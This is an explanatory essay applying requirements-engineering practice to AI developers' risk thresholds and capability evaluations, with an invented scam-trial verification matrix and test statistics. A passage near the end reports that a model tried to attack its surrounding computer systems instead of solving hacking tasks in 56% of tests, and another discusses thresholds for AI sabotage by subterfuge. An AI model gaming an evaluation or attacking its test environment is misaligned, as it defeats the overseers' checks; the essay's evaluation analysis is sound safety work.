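Mavin and colleagues tried the templates on one short section of a European certification document for aircraft engines. They broke its long paragraphs into separate requirements, rewrote each one, and counted eight kinds of defect before and after. The rewritten set had far fewer defects, and five of the eight kinds had disappeared. The evidence is weak because they tested only that section and were still changing the rules as they applied them.

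One of their rewritten requirements also shows where templates stop helping: "The Engine Control System shall not cause unacceptable thrust or power oscillations." It has a subject, an action and an object, and it is far shorter than the original, but "unacceptable" still means whatever the reader thinks it means. The rewriters were working on syntax and did not claim that a template could supply the missing numerical limit.

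### Anthropic's thresholds

Published AI thresholds can be checked against these rules phrase by phrase. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July lists four thresholds in a table, next to the company's plans and its recommendations for the industry.

A model reaches Anthropic's threshold for known types of chemical and biological weapons if it can "significantly help" people with "basic technical backgrounds" to "create/obtain and deploy" weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". "Significant" is on INCOSE's list of vague words to avoid. INCOSE also has a rule against slashes, which is justified here because a reader can't tell whether help with only one of the steps would count. Anthropic's example of a basic technical background, an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, usefully narrows that phrase.

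The biggest gap is that the threshold has no stated comparison, so two laboratories could both follow its wording and reach opposite conclusions. One might find that people with the model answer more written questions correctly than people with a search engine, and call the help significant. Another might find that nobody in either group could complete a realistic exercise, and say there was no significant help.

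Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons fills this gap by defining its terms in footnotes. A model meets the threshold if it can stand in for scarce experts, so that a well-resourced team could do what would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists. "Well-resourced" means, for example, having millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs, and "a small number" means, for example, hundreds. "Otherwise" can mean in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The weapons must be capable of consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. With these definitions, two testers could agree on whom to recruit and what to give the comparison group.

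They could still disagree about whether expertise is "currently the primary barrier", as the threshold assumes. That is an empirical claim, and it could become false even if the policy stayed the same. Anthropic revised this threshold in May so that it would better track the threat model of concern, according to the public log of its policy versions (Anthropic, 2026). In engineering terms, Anthropic validated the statement and found that it needed revision.

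The threshold for misaligned AI systems (systems that might pursue goals their developers did not intend) is worded much more loosely. It applies to systems that people rely on "highly" and that have "extensive" access to sensitive assets and a "moderate" capacity for acting on their own and by subterfuge, if sabotage with grave long-term consequences is "plausible". No footnote defines any of these four words, so two competent testers could disagree about all of them.

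Anthropic's imprecise wording is partly excusable because it does less harm when it triggers a modest duty early. When a system reaches this threshold, the industry should make a strong argument that the system will not carry out such sabotage, and Anthropic accepts that the argument may be fairly simple while the risk is merely plausible. The same wording would be a poor basis for deciding whether to halt a product.

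The fourth threshold covers AI that automates research, and it can be reached in two ways. Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or there could be "dramatic acceleration", meaning that AI capabilities progress at double the normal rate and automated research is plausibly a substantial cause. A footnote gives an example of doubling. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a year, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so doubling the rate means an 81-fold gain in one year, not an 18-fold one.

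Anthropic needed the footnote because an earlier version was ambiguous. In February, the policy referred to AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Outside readers pointed out after publication that this could mean doubling the rate of progress or doubling the productivity of researchers, which are different because twice as much research effort doesn't necessarily bring twice as much progress. Anthropic chose the first meaning in version 3.1, about five weeks after the text appeared.

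The doubling counts if Anthropic can "observe or expect" it. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that in November Anthropic declared this threshold met because of what it expected from future models, a day after saying that its newest released model had not met it. Both statements fit the wording, since the company's progress can meet the condition even if no model that a tester could examine does. An engineer would ask for two requirements, one about the company's progress and one about a model that can be tested.

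Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, so it asks for strong arguments instead of fixed tests. It admits the drawback that developers may differ greatly in what they consider a good assessment. It thinks the best remedy would be for third parties to decide which developers must make such arguments and whether the arguments are adequate. Those third parties would serve as the approving authority that INCOSE's definition presupposes.

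Experience also seems to have made Anthropic reluctant to set numerical requirements. In its first policy, it promised a safety buffer, expressed as a sixfold increase in scale, between one round of tests and the danger level. In 2024, it admitted that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that current techniques couldn't predict one with confidence. The statement was precise enough but not feasible. Anthropic also reported finishing a round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and responded by clarifying the interval and extending it to six months. It concluded that its policies needed more flexibility, though another developer might have decided to improve its measurements instead.

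There may be a legal motive too. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, not a statutory one, and says it will address laws that set specific thresholds, such as California's, in separate documents. In May, OpenAI (2026) similarly published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices match California's law and the EU's code of practice. Keeping its own policy separate from its regulatory documents leaves each company free to change the policy's wording when it chooses.

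### OpenAI's test of what to track

OpenAI applies a rule about measurement earlier, when it chooses which harms to set thresholds for. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* gives five criteria for tracking a capability. The risk should be "plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable". This approach dates from April 2025, when the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reached its second version, and in May 2026 OpenAI still called the framework the foundation of its work on the most serious risks.

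If a requirement isn't verifiable, engineers rewrite it or keep it as a goal with the word "should", and the need behind it stays on record. OpenAI's criteria, by contrast, exclude a risk from the tracked list if it isn't measurable. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the framework therefore covers only specific, named and measurable dangers. OpenAI reasonably answers that it measures progress on each tracked capability and builds safeguards to match, and that it can't do either for a danger nobody knows how to measure. The two positions are compatible if the untracked dangers are written down somewhere.

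Testers could also disagree about what must be measurable. OpenAI calls the risk measurable, but it measures the capability. For fraud, a laboratory can measure the capability by counting how many volunteers believe a model's messages, but it can't count the victims of a scam that hasn't happened.

Persuasion, the category relevant to the scam, is no longer on this list. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company had stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz regrets that persuasion isn't even in the category for further research. He accepts that society as a whole must deal with many aspects of persuasion but doesn't think this excuses OpenAI. Even if persuasion were on the list, one novice who takes £50,000 would probably not count as severe, so a developer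 that worries about such scams has to write its own threshold.

The phrase "cannot rule out" also changes the meaning of a threshold. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) said the company "cannot rule out" that a coming model has critical abilities under the framework. A threshold that applies only if the model has an ability requires evidence of danger before anyone acts. If it applies whenever the developer cannot rule out the ability, evidence of safety is required instead, so a weak or unfinished test leads to more caution. The second version is safer, but testers who disagree about how much evidence is enough to rule out an ability will also disagree about whether a model meets the threshold, however well the ability is defined.

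### How far experts agree

All this advice assumes that trained readers can recognise a good requirement. *AI-Assisted Requirements Engineering* (Levy, Winokur and colleagues, 2026) provides some data on this from a survey about 20 requirements for a system that tracks surgical instruments in operating theatres. The survey went to more than 300 systems engineers, and 21 completed it, most with at least eight years' experience. They judged whether each requirement was acceptable and which of seven criteria, adapted from INCOSE's, it violated.

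The share of engineers who found fault with a requirement ranged from 10% for one requirement to 84% for two others. For 12 of the 20 requirements, the share was between 40% and 70%, so at least 30% of the engineers disagreed with the majority. Based on the published counts, two engineers picked at random would give the same verdict on a requirement about 58% of the time. If each engineer had found fault at random, at the average rate of 64%, without reading the requirements, the figure would have been 54%.

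These were hard cases, because Levy and colleagues chose requirements on which AI models had disagreed. The engineers were also few, and all were volunteers. Some of the other results are inconsistent. One AI model supposedly matched the engineers' individual verdicts 85% of the time, but a model that sided with the majority on every requirement could have matched only about 70%. The chart of violated criteria shows 74% for "unambiguous", but Levy and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the requirements were clear. The raw counts are more reliable, and they suggest that checking a sentence against a list of good qualities isn't enough to make experts agree.

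Neither this survey nor the Rolls-Royce study examined whether better wording led to a better product or a fairer test. Their results support the modest precaution of having several people read each requirement independently. When Levy and colleagues needed a reliable verdict on the full set of requirements, three certified engineers reviewed each one separately and then met to settle their differences. An AI developer could go one step further by asking two test teams to each sketch a test for a draft threshold, then revising the wording where the sketches differ.

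### The scam in three drafts

An author who copied the style of the published thresholds might begin like this (all three drafts are invented):

> Draft 1. The model gives people with no experience of fraud significant help in running convincing investment scams.

This is better than the objection because it names one model instead of "AI", one kind of person instead of "anyone", and one act. But a tester would still have to decide what "significant" and "convincing" mean, and what to compare the help with.

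> Draft 2. If an adult with no experience of fraud, sales or finance uses the paid public version of the model for four weeks, with its safeguards on, that adult persuades more people over 60 to pay into a fake investment than a similar adult with only a web browser.

Draft 2 adds a comparison and the conditions from the developer's table. It drops "convincing", because a scam is convincing if people pay. It also drops the messaging app, which is one of several routes a scammer could choose and belongs in the risk scenario. The weak word is now "more", because one extra victim would satisfy it and could be due to luck. The draft also doesn't specify an action for anyone to take.

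> Draft 3. If a group of novices using the model persuades at least 10 (TBR) more of 100 simulated victims to pay than a group of novices using only a web browser, then the developer shall restrict the model to approved testers.

The condition is now measurable, and a reviewer can confirm whether the named party has done its duty. A glossary defines "novice" and "simulated victim" using the details from Draft 2, which keeps the sentence short. The draft counts extra victims instead of using a ratio because, if the browser group persuaded nobody, twice that number would still be zero, and a model that also persuaded nobody would meet the condition.

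"TBR" stands for "to be resolved". NASA prefers that the author give a best estimate, explain the reasoning, and record who will settle the figure and by when, rather than leave a blank. Here the 10 is a guess, and the author might note beside it that the head of the fraud team will replace it before the trial begins.

Two teams could build similar trials from Draft 3, but they would learn only whether the novices got the money. "Persuades" covers finding a likely victim, winning their trust, answering their doubts and getting them past the bank's warning. The model might help with only one of these, and the teams couldn't tell which from a single count of payments.

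## Breaking the harm into testable parts and filling in a verification matrix

When engineers can't check a requirement in one go, they split it into narrower ones, a practice they call flow-down. In an invented example, the council decides that its crossing must also serve blind patients and writes: "The crossing shall be safe for people who can't see the signal." A technician can't test that directly, so the engineer derives three requirements from it: the signal shall sound a tone while the green figure shows; the tone shall reach 70 decibels at the far kerb; and the button post shall carry a raised arrow that points across the road. Each has an obvious check, and she records the original requirement as the parent of all three.

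According to NASA, derived requirements come from constraints, from matters that the higher-level instructions imply without stating, and from the chosen design. The tone requirement comes from the design, since the council could have fitted a button that vibrates. If the council changes its mind, the engineer can follow the links down from the parent requirement to find the two to delete. She can also follow a link up to explain to a contractor, years later, why the post has an arrow.

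NASA's checklist for reviewers includes two questions about such a split: whether each requirement is necessary to meet its parent, and whether the functions are together sufficient. A reviewer can check necessity by crossing out a requirement and asking what would go wrong without it. Sufficiency is harder to check, because the reviewer has to think of something nobody has written down. For example, a blind patient could hear the tone, find the arrow and still walk into a van parked on the crossing.

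### When to stop splitting

Engineers could keep splitting requirements indefinitely, so they need a rule for when to stop. In *Requirements Writing Cheat Sheet*, Berenbach (2019) recommends adding derived requirements until there is enough information to specify test cases. He says the derived requirements "satisfice" the broad one, meaning they cover it well enough, because a broad requirement can't be specified completely.

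Berenbach words the rule in two ways, and the difference matters for AI. He first asks for enough information to define "one or more" test cases, and later for all the test cases that stakeholders need before they accept that the requirement is met. The first version is very easy to satisfy. A tester could derive a single test from "AI will make investment scams easy for anyone", such as asking the model for a scam letter, and stop there. Under the stricter version, the tester would at least have to find out whether the objector would accept that one letter as an answer.

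Draft 3, the developer's statement about novices and simulated victims, arguably passes even the stricter version, since a team could specify the whole trial from it. If the developer can only release or restrict the model, one count of payments is enough and the splitting can stop. But a developer usually has other options, such as blocking one kind of request, and to choose among them it has to know which part of the scam the model makes easier. A four-week trial is also too slow to repeat for every new version of a model, while a test of one part might take an evening. So a sensible rule for AI is to stop splitting when the test results are enough to choose among the decision-maker's options.

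Splitting a harm also works differently from splitting a requirement. If the crossing's tone is too quiet, the crossing fails its parent requirement, however good the arrow is. A scam also fails if any one of its steps fails, but in that case failure is what the developer wants. If a developer shows that novices can't manage a certain step, and that the model doesn't help them with it, then that route to the harm is closed. But, as Gekker and colleagues note, a threat model often has more than one path to harm, and ruling out the harm requires finding a blocked step on every path.

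### Four ways to check

Once she has a requirement narrow enough to check, the engineer chooses a method. NASA recognises four: test, demonstration, inspection and analysis.

In a test, engineers use the product under controlled conditions and record detailed data. NASA calls this the most resource-intensive method. Testing suits AI claims about a rate or a comparison, such as the claim that novices with the model get more payments than novices with a browser. Less resource-intensive methods are not enough for such claims, because the answer depends on the size of a difference.

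A demonstration shows that a product can do something, without collecting much data. NASA's examples include a pilot reaching for every control in a cockpit mock-up and a test pilot flying an aircraft once at the edge of its limits. In AI, an expert red-teamer plays the test pilot's role, and the method suits claims that a model can do something at all. If the expert gets a usable scam script out of the model, the claim is true, but a failed attempt doesn't show that it's false, because she might have succeeded with more time or a better idea.

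Inspection means looking at the product, or at drawings, documents and records. For AI, it mostly suits requirements placed on the developer. If a developer must restrict a model to approved testers, an inspector can compare the list of approved testers with the accounts that have used the model.

Much of the law on AI can be checked only in this way. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, sort the Act's duties for high-risk systems into eleven broad requirements, split each into narrower ones, and attach methods labelled as controls or tests. Controls are safeguards in an organisation's processes and documents. All seven methods for human oversight are controls, while five of the seven for technical robustness are tests. The labels are debatable. For example, one control is to confirm that an operator can take over from the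 system at any time, but an engineer would probably want to see somebody do it, which would make it a demonstration. Buscemi and colleagues accept that others could split the same duties differently.

Analysis uses calculation or simulation instead of the product itself, generally because the product isn't available yet. Anthropic used analysis when it relied on what it expected of future models to declare that it had met its research threshold. Analysis also suits harms that nobody can reproduce in a test, such as a country's total losses to scams in a year.

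NASA allows a product to be verified by its similarity to an older one, a form of analysis that AI developers should use with care. METR's sample wording for developers behind the frontier uses this reasoning when it treats a model as safe partly because it scores below the leading models of early 2024. The argument is reasonable when the gap is wide, but it is weak for a model that is almost the same as a tested one. Gekker and colleagues point out that seemingly minor factors, such as the style of the code in a task, can change a model's success rate noticeably.

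### What goes in each column

Engineers record all this in the verification matrix, with at least one row for each requirement. NASA includes only "shall" statements, not goals or background facts, and each statement needs a unique identifier and a specific source document.

O'Reilly's *VVT Activities During Definition*, part of a textbook on testing engineered systems, adds to each row when in the product's life the check will happen and the procedure for doing it. Scukanec and van Gaasbeek, who worked at the aerospace company Northrop Grumman, argue in *A Day in the Life of a Verification Requirement* (2010) that naming a method is "necessary, but not sufficient". They want each entry to state the purpose of the check, the method, the environment, any special conditions and the expected result.

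| Column | Entry for an AI evaluation | Mistake that it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A number that no other row has | Two teams file results for different claims under one name |
| Source | The threat model, with the field or paragraph | Nobody remembers which worry the test was for |
| "Shall" statement | The full text | Readers work from somebody's paraphrase |
| Method | One of the four, or several | A single demonstration passes for a test |
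| Environment and special conditions | Model version, safeguards on or off, tools, time allowed | A result for one version gets applied to another |
| Success criterion | The result that will count, fixed in advance | The team picks the mark after seeing the score |
| Timing | Before training ends, before release, or each month after | The result arrives when the decision is over |
| Procedure | The steps, in enough detail to repeat | A second team can't reproduce the result |
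| Result | The outcome, and anything that went differently from the plan | A spoiled run counts as a pass |

In one of Scukanec and van Gaasbeek's examples, two rows cover the same requirement, that a spacecraft's radio must reach the recovery crews before and after landing. One row is a laboratory test of the radio's frequencies and power, and the other is a demonstration of the production radio communicating with the crews in realistic surroundings. Both rows still have "TBD" (to be determined) where the standard or the range should be, so a reader can see that neither check is ready to run.

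The identifier column is apparently the easiest to get wrong. Scukanec and van Gaasbeek number their sample requirements PR-1 to PR-4, but the rows of their sample matrix are PR-1, PR-2, PR-4 and PR-5. PR-3, the requirement about replacing parts without moving cables, has no row, and the row for PR-5 refers to a requirement that doesn't exist. Berenbach's sample database uses the number 10.1.3 for two different blood analyser requirements, and 11.3.1.1 for two more. Specialists made these mistakes in short teaching examples, and a large project may have thousands of rows.

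### From a decision to a danger level

Gekker and colleagues break down AI harms in a fixed order, with each step narrowing the next: the decision, the threat model and risk scenario, the critical capability, and the threshold. In their example, software developers attack critical infrastructure from the inside, which leads to a test of moving from one computer to another within the network.

The decision comes first because it affects how much a test has to report. This step asks whether the result will be the only ground for releasing the system, and whether experts or a program will judge it. In the example, the judges are experts, who can make use of a half-finished attack, whereas a program would need a plain yes or no.

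For the third step, they recommend prioritizing measurable abilities that make a critical difference to the attacker. These are usually the bottlenecks, the hardest parts of the work, or the abilities that let an attacker operate on a much larger scale. The insider example leaves out general programming because the insiders can already program. A tester who skipped this step might well include it, since programming is easy to test and models are good at it, but the score would have no bearing on the decision.

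The threshold then has to be convenient to measure, correspond closely to the threat model, and be clear enough that experts who see the results can agree on whether the system has crossed it. The system crosses the threshold that Gekker and colleagues choose if, 10% of the time, it writes code that moves through the network and causes damage, such as wiping the server the code runs on. Testers could run the code against the security products that infrastructure in the decision maker's region must use.

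The link between the 10% and the scenario is the weakest in the chain. A paragraph earlier, they suggest a threshold under which the attack escapes detection "with high probability", but they don't explain why this becomes one attempt in ten. The danger of a one-in-ten success rate depends on how often the insider can try. With seven independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%. If the security team catches the insider after the first failure, the chance stays at 10%. The scenario specifies the attacker, the target and the year, but it would also have to specify the number of attempts before anyone could defend the 10% figure.

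They also explain how to score a task with several steps. One cybersecurity benchmark gives a model a single mark for finishing the whole task alone, and separately measures its average success on the sub-tasks. The single mark suits worries about AI systems that act on their own, while the sub-task score suits worries about people who use AI for the parts they can't do, such as the novice scammer.

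Google DeepMind's 2025 cyber framework starts from attacks that people have observed. It groups them into attack chains, looks for the bottlenecks in each chain, and derives tasks for the model from those bottlenecks. This gives the top of the breakdown from harm to tasks some evidence. The drawback is that there is no record of new kinds of attack, which may be what AI makes possible.

Meta publishes the top of such a chain in its Frontier AI Framework. In one case, the outcome to prevent is the automated compromise of a well-defended corporate network. Below that is a threat scenario, which lists the attack's techniques and a cost limit. The next level down is an enabling capability: solving complex capture-the-flag challenges, competition puzzles in which the player finds a hidden piece of text, as reliably as a professional. Such puzzles don't always involve security, so the link between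 solving them and compromising a network needs checking. Gekker and colleagues found that one competition, whose puzzles several teams had used to test models, included a maze stored inside a machine-learning model. A model could improve its score on that set without getting better at breaking into a network.

Another of Meta's outcomes, "Widespread economic damage to individuals or corporations via scaled long-form fraud and scams", is close to the running example. A developer worried about novice scammers could use it as a parent, but would then have to argue that many small thefts by novices add up to "widespread" damage, and the flow-down would make that argument visible.

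### A link that failed on the way to Mars

NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander in December 1999. An outside panel led by Tom Young concluded that the most probable cause was a false signal. Warwick reported in FlightGlobal that false signals arose when the landing legs unfolded, and that the software could not reject them. The likely result, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Faults NASA's Mars Missions*, was that the descent engines shut down about 130 feet (40 metres) above the ground and the lander hit the surface at about 50 miles an hour.

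The fault involved both the legs, whose touchdown sensors produced the signal, and the software, which needed a rule for handling it. A derived requirement such as "The software shall ignore touchdown signals while the legs are unfolding" (the wording is invented) would connect the two, with the behaviour of the legs as its source. An engineer who checked only the software would have had no reason to think about the legs.

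The tests should have caught the problem anyway. But the testers had wired the touchdown sensors incorrectly, so the false signals never appeared, and nobody repeated the tests with the right wiring. In a matrix, the wiring belongs under special conditions. A "passed" result doesn't verify the requirement if the product wasn't connected as the row required, and correcting the wiring afterwards doesn't make that result valid.

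The same thing can easily happen in an AI evaluation. Suppose the messaging app in a scam trial cuts off every reply after 200 characters. The novices with the model do badly, and the developer records that the model gives little help. An engineer fixes the app the following week, but the old result stays in the matrix unless someone reopens the row.

The lander is an imperfect example because its loss had several plausible causes. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), by a review board at the NASA laboratory that worked on the mission, reached that conclusion. According to SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, the plausible causes included the early engine shutdown, a loss of control during the descent, and ground too rough for the lander's design. The outside panel also found that the lander and its companion orbiter were underfunded by about 30%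 from the start, and blamed this for inadequate preparation. Broken links of this kind are probably more common when teams lack the time to repeat tests.

### Links in the developers' frameworks

The most detailed assessment so far of how well AI developers connect their threat models to their tests comes from SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published safety frameworks of twelve companies in December 2025, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance. One researcher initially scored governance and another scored everything else, on a scale from 0 to 100%. Two more then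 checked all the scores for consistency.

Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could close many of their gaps by doing what a competitor already does.

Three of the criteria deal with the links directly. Stelling and colleagues use "key risk indicator" to mean a measurable sign of how dangerous a model is, such as a test score, and "key control indicator" to mean a measurable sign of how well the safeguards work.

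| What the criterion covers | Best score | The rest |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling how a risk leads to harm | Meta 41%, xAI 31% | 4% to 29% |
| Stating risk indicators as numbers | OpenAI stands out | Eight of the twelve at 10% or below |
| Arguing from the risk model that each pair of thresholds keeps the danger tolerable | Google DeepMind 50% | OpenAI and Meta 25%; six at 10% or below |

Scores are low along the whole chain. Only Meta and xAI publish concrete threat scenarios or routes to harm, and the best of these are xAI's five steps towards a biological or chemical weapon. No company gives a likelihood and a severity for its risk models, or a numerical target for its safeguards, such as a limit on how often users may get round them. On the upward link, feeding red-team discoveries back into risk models, every company scored 10% or below. When a red team finds a new route to harm, the threat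 model should change, but none of the frameworks clearly commits the company to changing it.

These percentages reflect only what the frameworks promise, because Stelling and colleagues left out research papers, the reports that accompany new models, and internal practice. A company could keep a complete verification matrix internally and score nothing for it. They also checked whether each commitment exists, not how good it is. They call their benchmark aspirational, and its lead author, Siméon Campos, also co-wrote their paper. SaferAI discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Rankings can also depend on the evidence considered. Meta finishes just ahead of Google DeepMind here, but AI Lab Watch, which considers a wider range of evidence, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

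Some of the policies have changed since they were scored. Stelling and colleagues scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced with a third version in February 2026, so the top score in the table of companies belongs to a policy that no longer applies. It is hard to guess how the current version would score. The definitions in its footnotes would probably earn credit for precision, but it would lose credit on a criterion that rewards numerical indicators, because the company now asks for strong arguments instead of fixed tests. xAI's framework also became less specific. The draft had specific capability thresholds, but the final version, from August 2025, dropped them. By then, xAI had already released Grok 4, whose scores on cyber evaluations exceeded the draft's thresholds.

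### Letting software keep the links

Keeping links up to date is largely clerical work, and people do it badly. *Integrating High-Level Requirements to Low-Level Tests with Machine-Readable V&V Specifications* (Arief, Akarma and colleagues, 2026) presents vnvspec, a free program that does much of this work. Engineers write each requirement as a small data record with an identifier, a statement, a method and acceptance criteria. The program rejects duplicate identifiers and circular links, and warns about test results that refer to nonexistent requirements. It would have caught the numbering slips in both teaching examples. If a requirement needs a test and has none, the program leaves it open instead of counting it as met.

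Arief and colleagues use three levels: what the user needs, a technical requirement with a measure and a limit, and the tests themselves. In their example, a medical service must not return a diagnosis when the quality of an input image is outside the permitted range. From this they derive the technical requirement that the service reject images with a blur score above 0.35. A programmer writes an ordinary software test with the requirement's number above it, and the program collects the result when the test runs.

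The example also shows what such a program can't do. An image can be too dark, or cropped in the wrong place, without being blurred, so the derived requirement covers only part of its parent, even though the link between them is recorded correctly. The wording may also be wrong. Arief and colleagues give the variance of the Laplacian as the blur measure, which normally rises as an image gets sharper. Unless they have inverted it, a programmer who followed the requirement literally would reject the sharp images and keep the blurred ones. They acknowledge that their program checks phrasing, and that a precise, verifiable requirement can still be the wrong one.

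The evidence for the tool is slight. It was tested on itself, on one machine, with a specification of 36 requirements and 449 tests. The paper reports that all 36 requirements had passing evidence, that the check takes about half a second, and that the process caught some real faults during development. The part that looks for badly worded requirements was tested by planting defects in each of the 36 statements. It found all 36 added escape clauses and every removal of the acceptance criteria, but only 17 of 36 vague terms and none of the 36 added second obligations. It also issued 62 warnings about the unaltered specification, none serious enough to block it.

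Arief and colleagues say these results don't show whether the tool saves effort, finds more defects than an ordinary process, or shortens an audit. They plan a study with outside teams. The program is attractive to an AI developer because it accepts evidence from other sources, including language models that it runs and results that a person records by hand. Someone would have to enter the results of a trial with human novices by hand, so the wiring problem would remain.

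### The scam as a matrix

The developer can now split "persuades" in Draft 3 into its four steps, from finding a likely victim to getting past the bank's warning. In this invented matrix, Draft 3 is the parent, F-1, and each step has its own row. N1 to N4 are pass marks that nobody has set yet.

| No. | Source | Requirement | Method and set-up | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-1 | The objection at the review meeting | If novices with the model persuade at least N1 more of 100 simulated victims to pay than novices with a browser, then the developer shall restrict the model to approved testers. | Test: four-week trial, safeguards on. Inspection: access list | N1 (the guess was 10) |
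| F-1.1 | F-1; "Target" in the threat table | If novices with the model find at least N2 more of the 40 likely victims among 400 invented profiles than novices with a browser, then the developer shall block requests to rank strangers by how easy they are to deceive. | Test: one evening | N2 |
| F-1.2 | F-1; "Harmful act" | If first messages from novices with the model draw at least N3 more replies per 100 volunteers over 60 than messages from novices with a browser, then the developer shall flag accounts that request such messages in bulk. | Test: one week, with genuine messages mixed in | N3 |
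| F-1.3 | F-1; "Harmful act" | If novices with the model keep at least N4 more of 100 volunteers willing to invest after five scripted doubts than novices with a browser, then the developer shall add requests for answers to such doubts to the fraud list. | Test: one-hour text chats | N4 |
| F-1.4 | F-1; "Situation" | If an expert tester gets the model to write a script for talking a customer past a bank's fraud warning, then the developer shall add that request to the fraud list. | Demonstration: one working day, safeguards on | One usable script; "usable" to be defined |

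The rows are separate because each leads to a different action. F-1 has two methods. The trial shows whether the condition holds, and the access list shows whether the developer then did its duty. F-1.4 uses demonstration because a single script is enough to help a scammer, and scripts are easy to pass on. If the tester fails to get one within the day, the team should record how long she tried and leave the row open. No row uses analysis because the model is finished and can be tested.

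Dropping F-1 would be a mistake, even though it costs far more than the other four rows together, because small gains at each step multiply. Suppose that novices with a browser get 60 victims in 100 through each step, and that the steps are independent. The share who pay is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 13 in 100. If the model raises each step from 60 to 70, the share becomes 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24 in 100. With a pass mark of 15 extra victims for each step, the team would find nothing to act on, yet 11 more people in 100 would lose their money. F-1, with its provisional mark of 10, would catch the increase. Engineers deal with the same problem by testing the parts and then, where practicable, testing as much of the whole system as they can.

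Conversely, the model might double the number of likely victims that a novice finds but leave F-1 unchanged, because the bank's warning still stops nearly everyone. The developer then knows where the bottleneck is and that its conclusion depends on the bank's warning. If banks withdrew the warning, the link from F-1.4 to the "Situation" field would show which row to reopen.

Tracing the links from the threat table down to the matrix shows that no row covers whether one novice can keep ten conversations going at once, although the table gives the harm as £5,000 from each of ten victims in four weeks of evenings. This may be where a model helps most, since it doesn't lose track of what it told each person. Gekker and colleagues single out this kind of ability because it lets an attacker operate on a larger scale. The team could add a sixth row, but it is simpler to add a special condition to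 F-1 that each novice shall handle ten victims over the same four weeks. With 100 simulated victims, each group would have ten novices, and one unusually charming novice could add several victims to a group's total without any help from the model.

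## Setting the pass mark and reading the result

The scam matrix still has the placeholders N1 to N4 where its pass marks should be. Even the council's crossing needed more than a single number for its pass mark. Its acceptance criterion, 20 seconds or more of green on each of ten presses, sets the measure (seconds of green), the number of trials (ten) and the tolerated error (no short greens). It doesn't cover what happens if the button jams on the seventh press. Somebody would then have to decide whether the signal has failed or the technician should start again, and that is harder to decide fairly when the contractor is waiting to be paid.

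| What to fix | At the crossing | In an AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Seconds of green | Payments, tasks finished, or points on a marking scheme |
| Comparison | None; 20 seconds is a fixed figure | People with a browser, an older model, or an expert's score |
| Number of trials | Ten presses | Runs, tasks and people, counted separately |
| Tolerated error | No short greens | The chance of clearing a dangerous model, and of restricting a harmless one |
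| Scoring rules | Start the watch when the figure lights up | How to count cheating, partial success and people who drop out |
| Inconclusive result | A jammed button | Too few trials, a broken tool, or a score between two marks |

Gekker and colleagues want experts to agree on all thresholds while they design the test, because a disagreement then does far less damage than a dispute over a finished result. Teams most often leave the last row of the table blank. Arief and colleagues' program has three verdicts (pass, fail and inconclusive) and signals each one differently, so a developer can stop a release for a fail or an inconclusive result. By default, it counts a requirement as inconclusive if one piece of evidence is inconclusive and none fails. A team with only "pass" and "fail" has to file a spoiled test under one of them, and is more likely to choose "pass" when the schedule is tight.

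### When a model never succeeds

Developers often want to report that a model lacks an ability because it failed every attempt. This is a statistical claim, since a model can fail a task on one run and complete it on the next with the same instructions.

Suppose the model has the same chance p of succeeding on every run, and the runs are independent. The chance of n failures in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, which is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). With no successes in 10 runs, the bound is about 26%. It takes 59 runs without a success to bring the bound down to 5%, and 299 to reach 1%.

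By the same formula, ten successful button presses at the crossing are consistent with a signal that fails a quarter of the time. This isn't a concern there, because the same timer handles every press and the engineer can open the box and inspect it. Testers can't inspect an AI model this way, so the number of runs matters much more.

Gekker and colleagues set the threshold in their insider example at success in 10% of attempts. Testers need 29 failures in a row to say with 95% confidence that a model is below it. If they stop at 10, a model exactly at the threshold has about a one in three chance of failing every run. But if they require 29 failures in a row, they would flag a model that succeeds only 5% of the time about three times out of four, because it would succeed at least once.

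OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a zero of this kind. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and deliberately left them a way to attack the surrounding computer systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests, while the newer Astra never tried. Ten tests would be enough to show that Astra attempts such attacks less often, but a reader needs the number of tests to judge how close its true rate is to zero. At 95% confidence, no attempts in 10 tests is consistent with a true rate of up to 26%, and none in 299 with a rate of up to 1%.

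The bound also applies only to the task that the testers ran. Suppose a model always solves a particular 30% of the tasks in a field and always fails the rest. If the testers pick one task at random and run it 59 times, they have a 70% chance of seeing no successes and reporting a success rate below 5%. If they pick 59 different tasks at random and run each once, they will almost certainly see several successes. Repeated runs measure how much the model varies on one task, so a claim about the whole field needs a wider sample of tasks.

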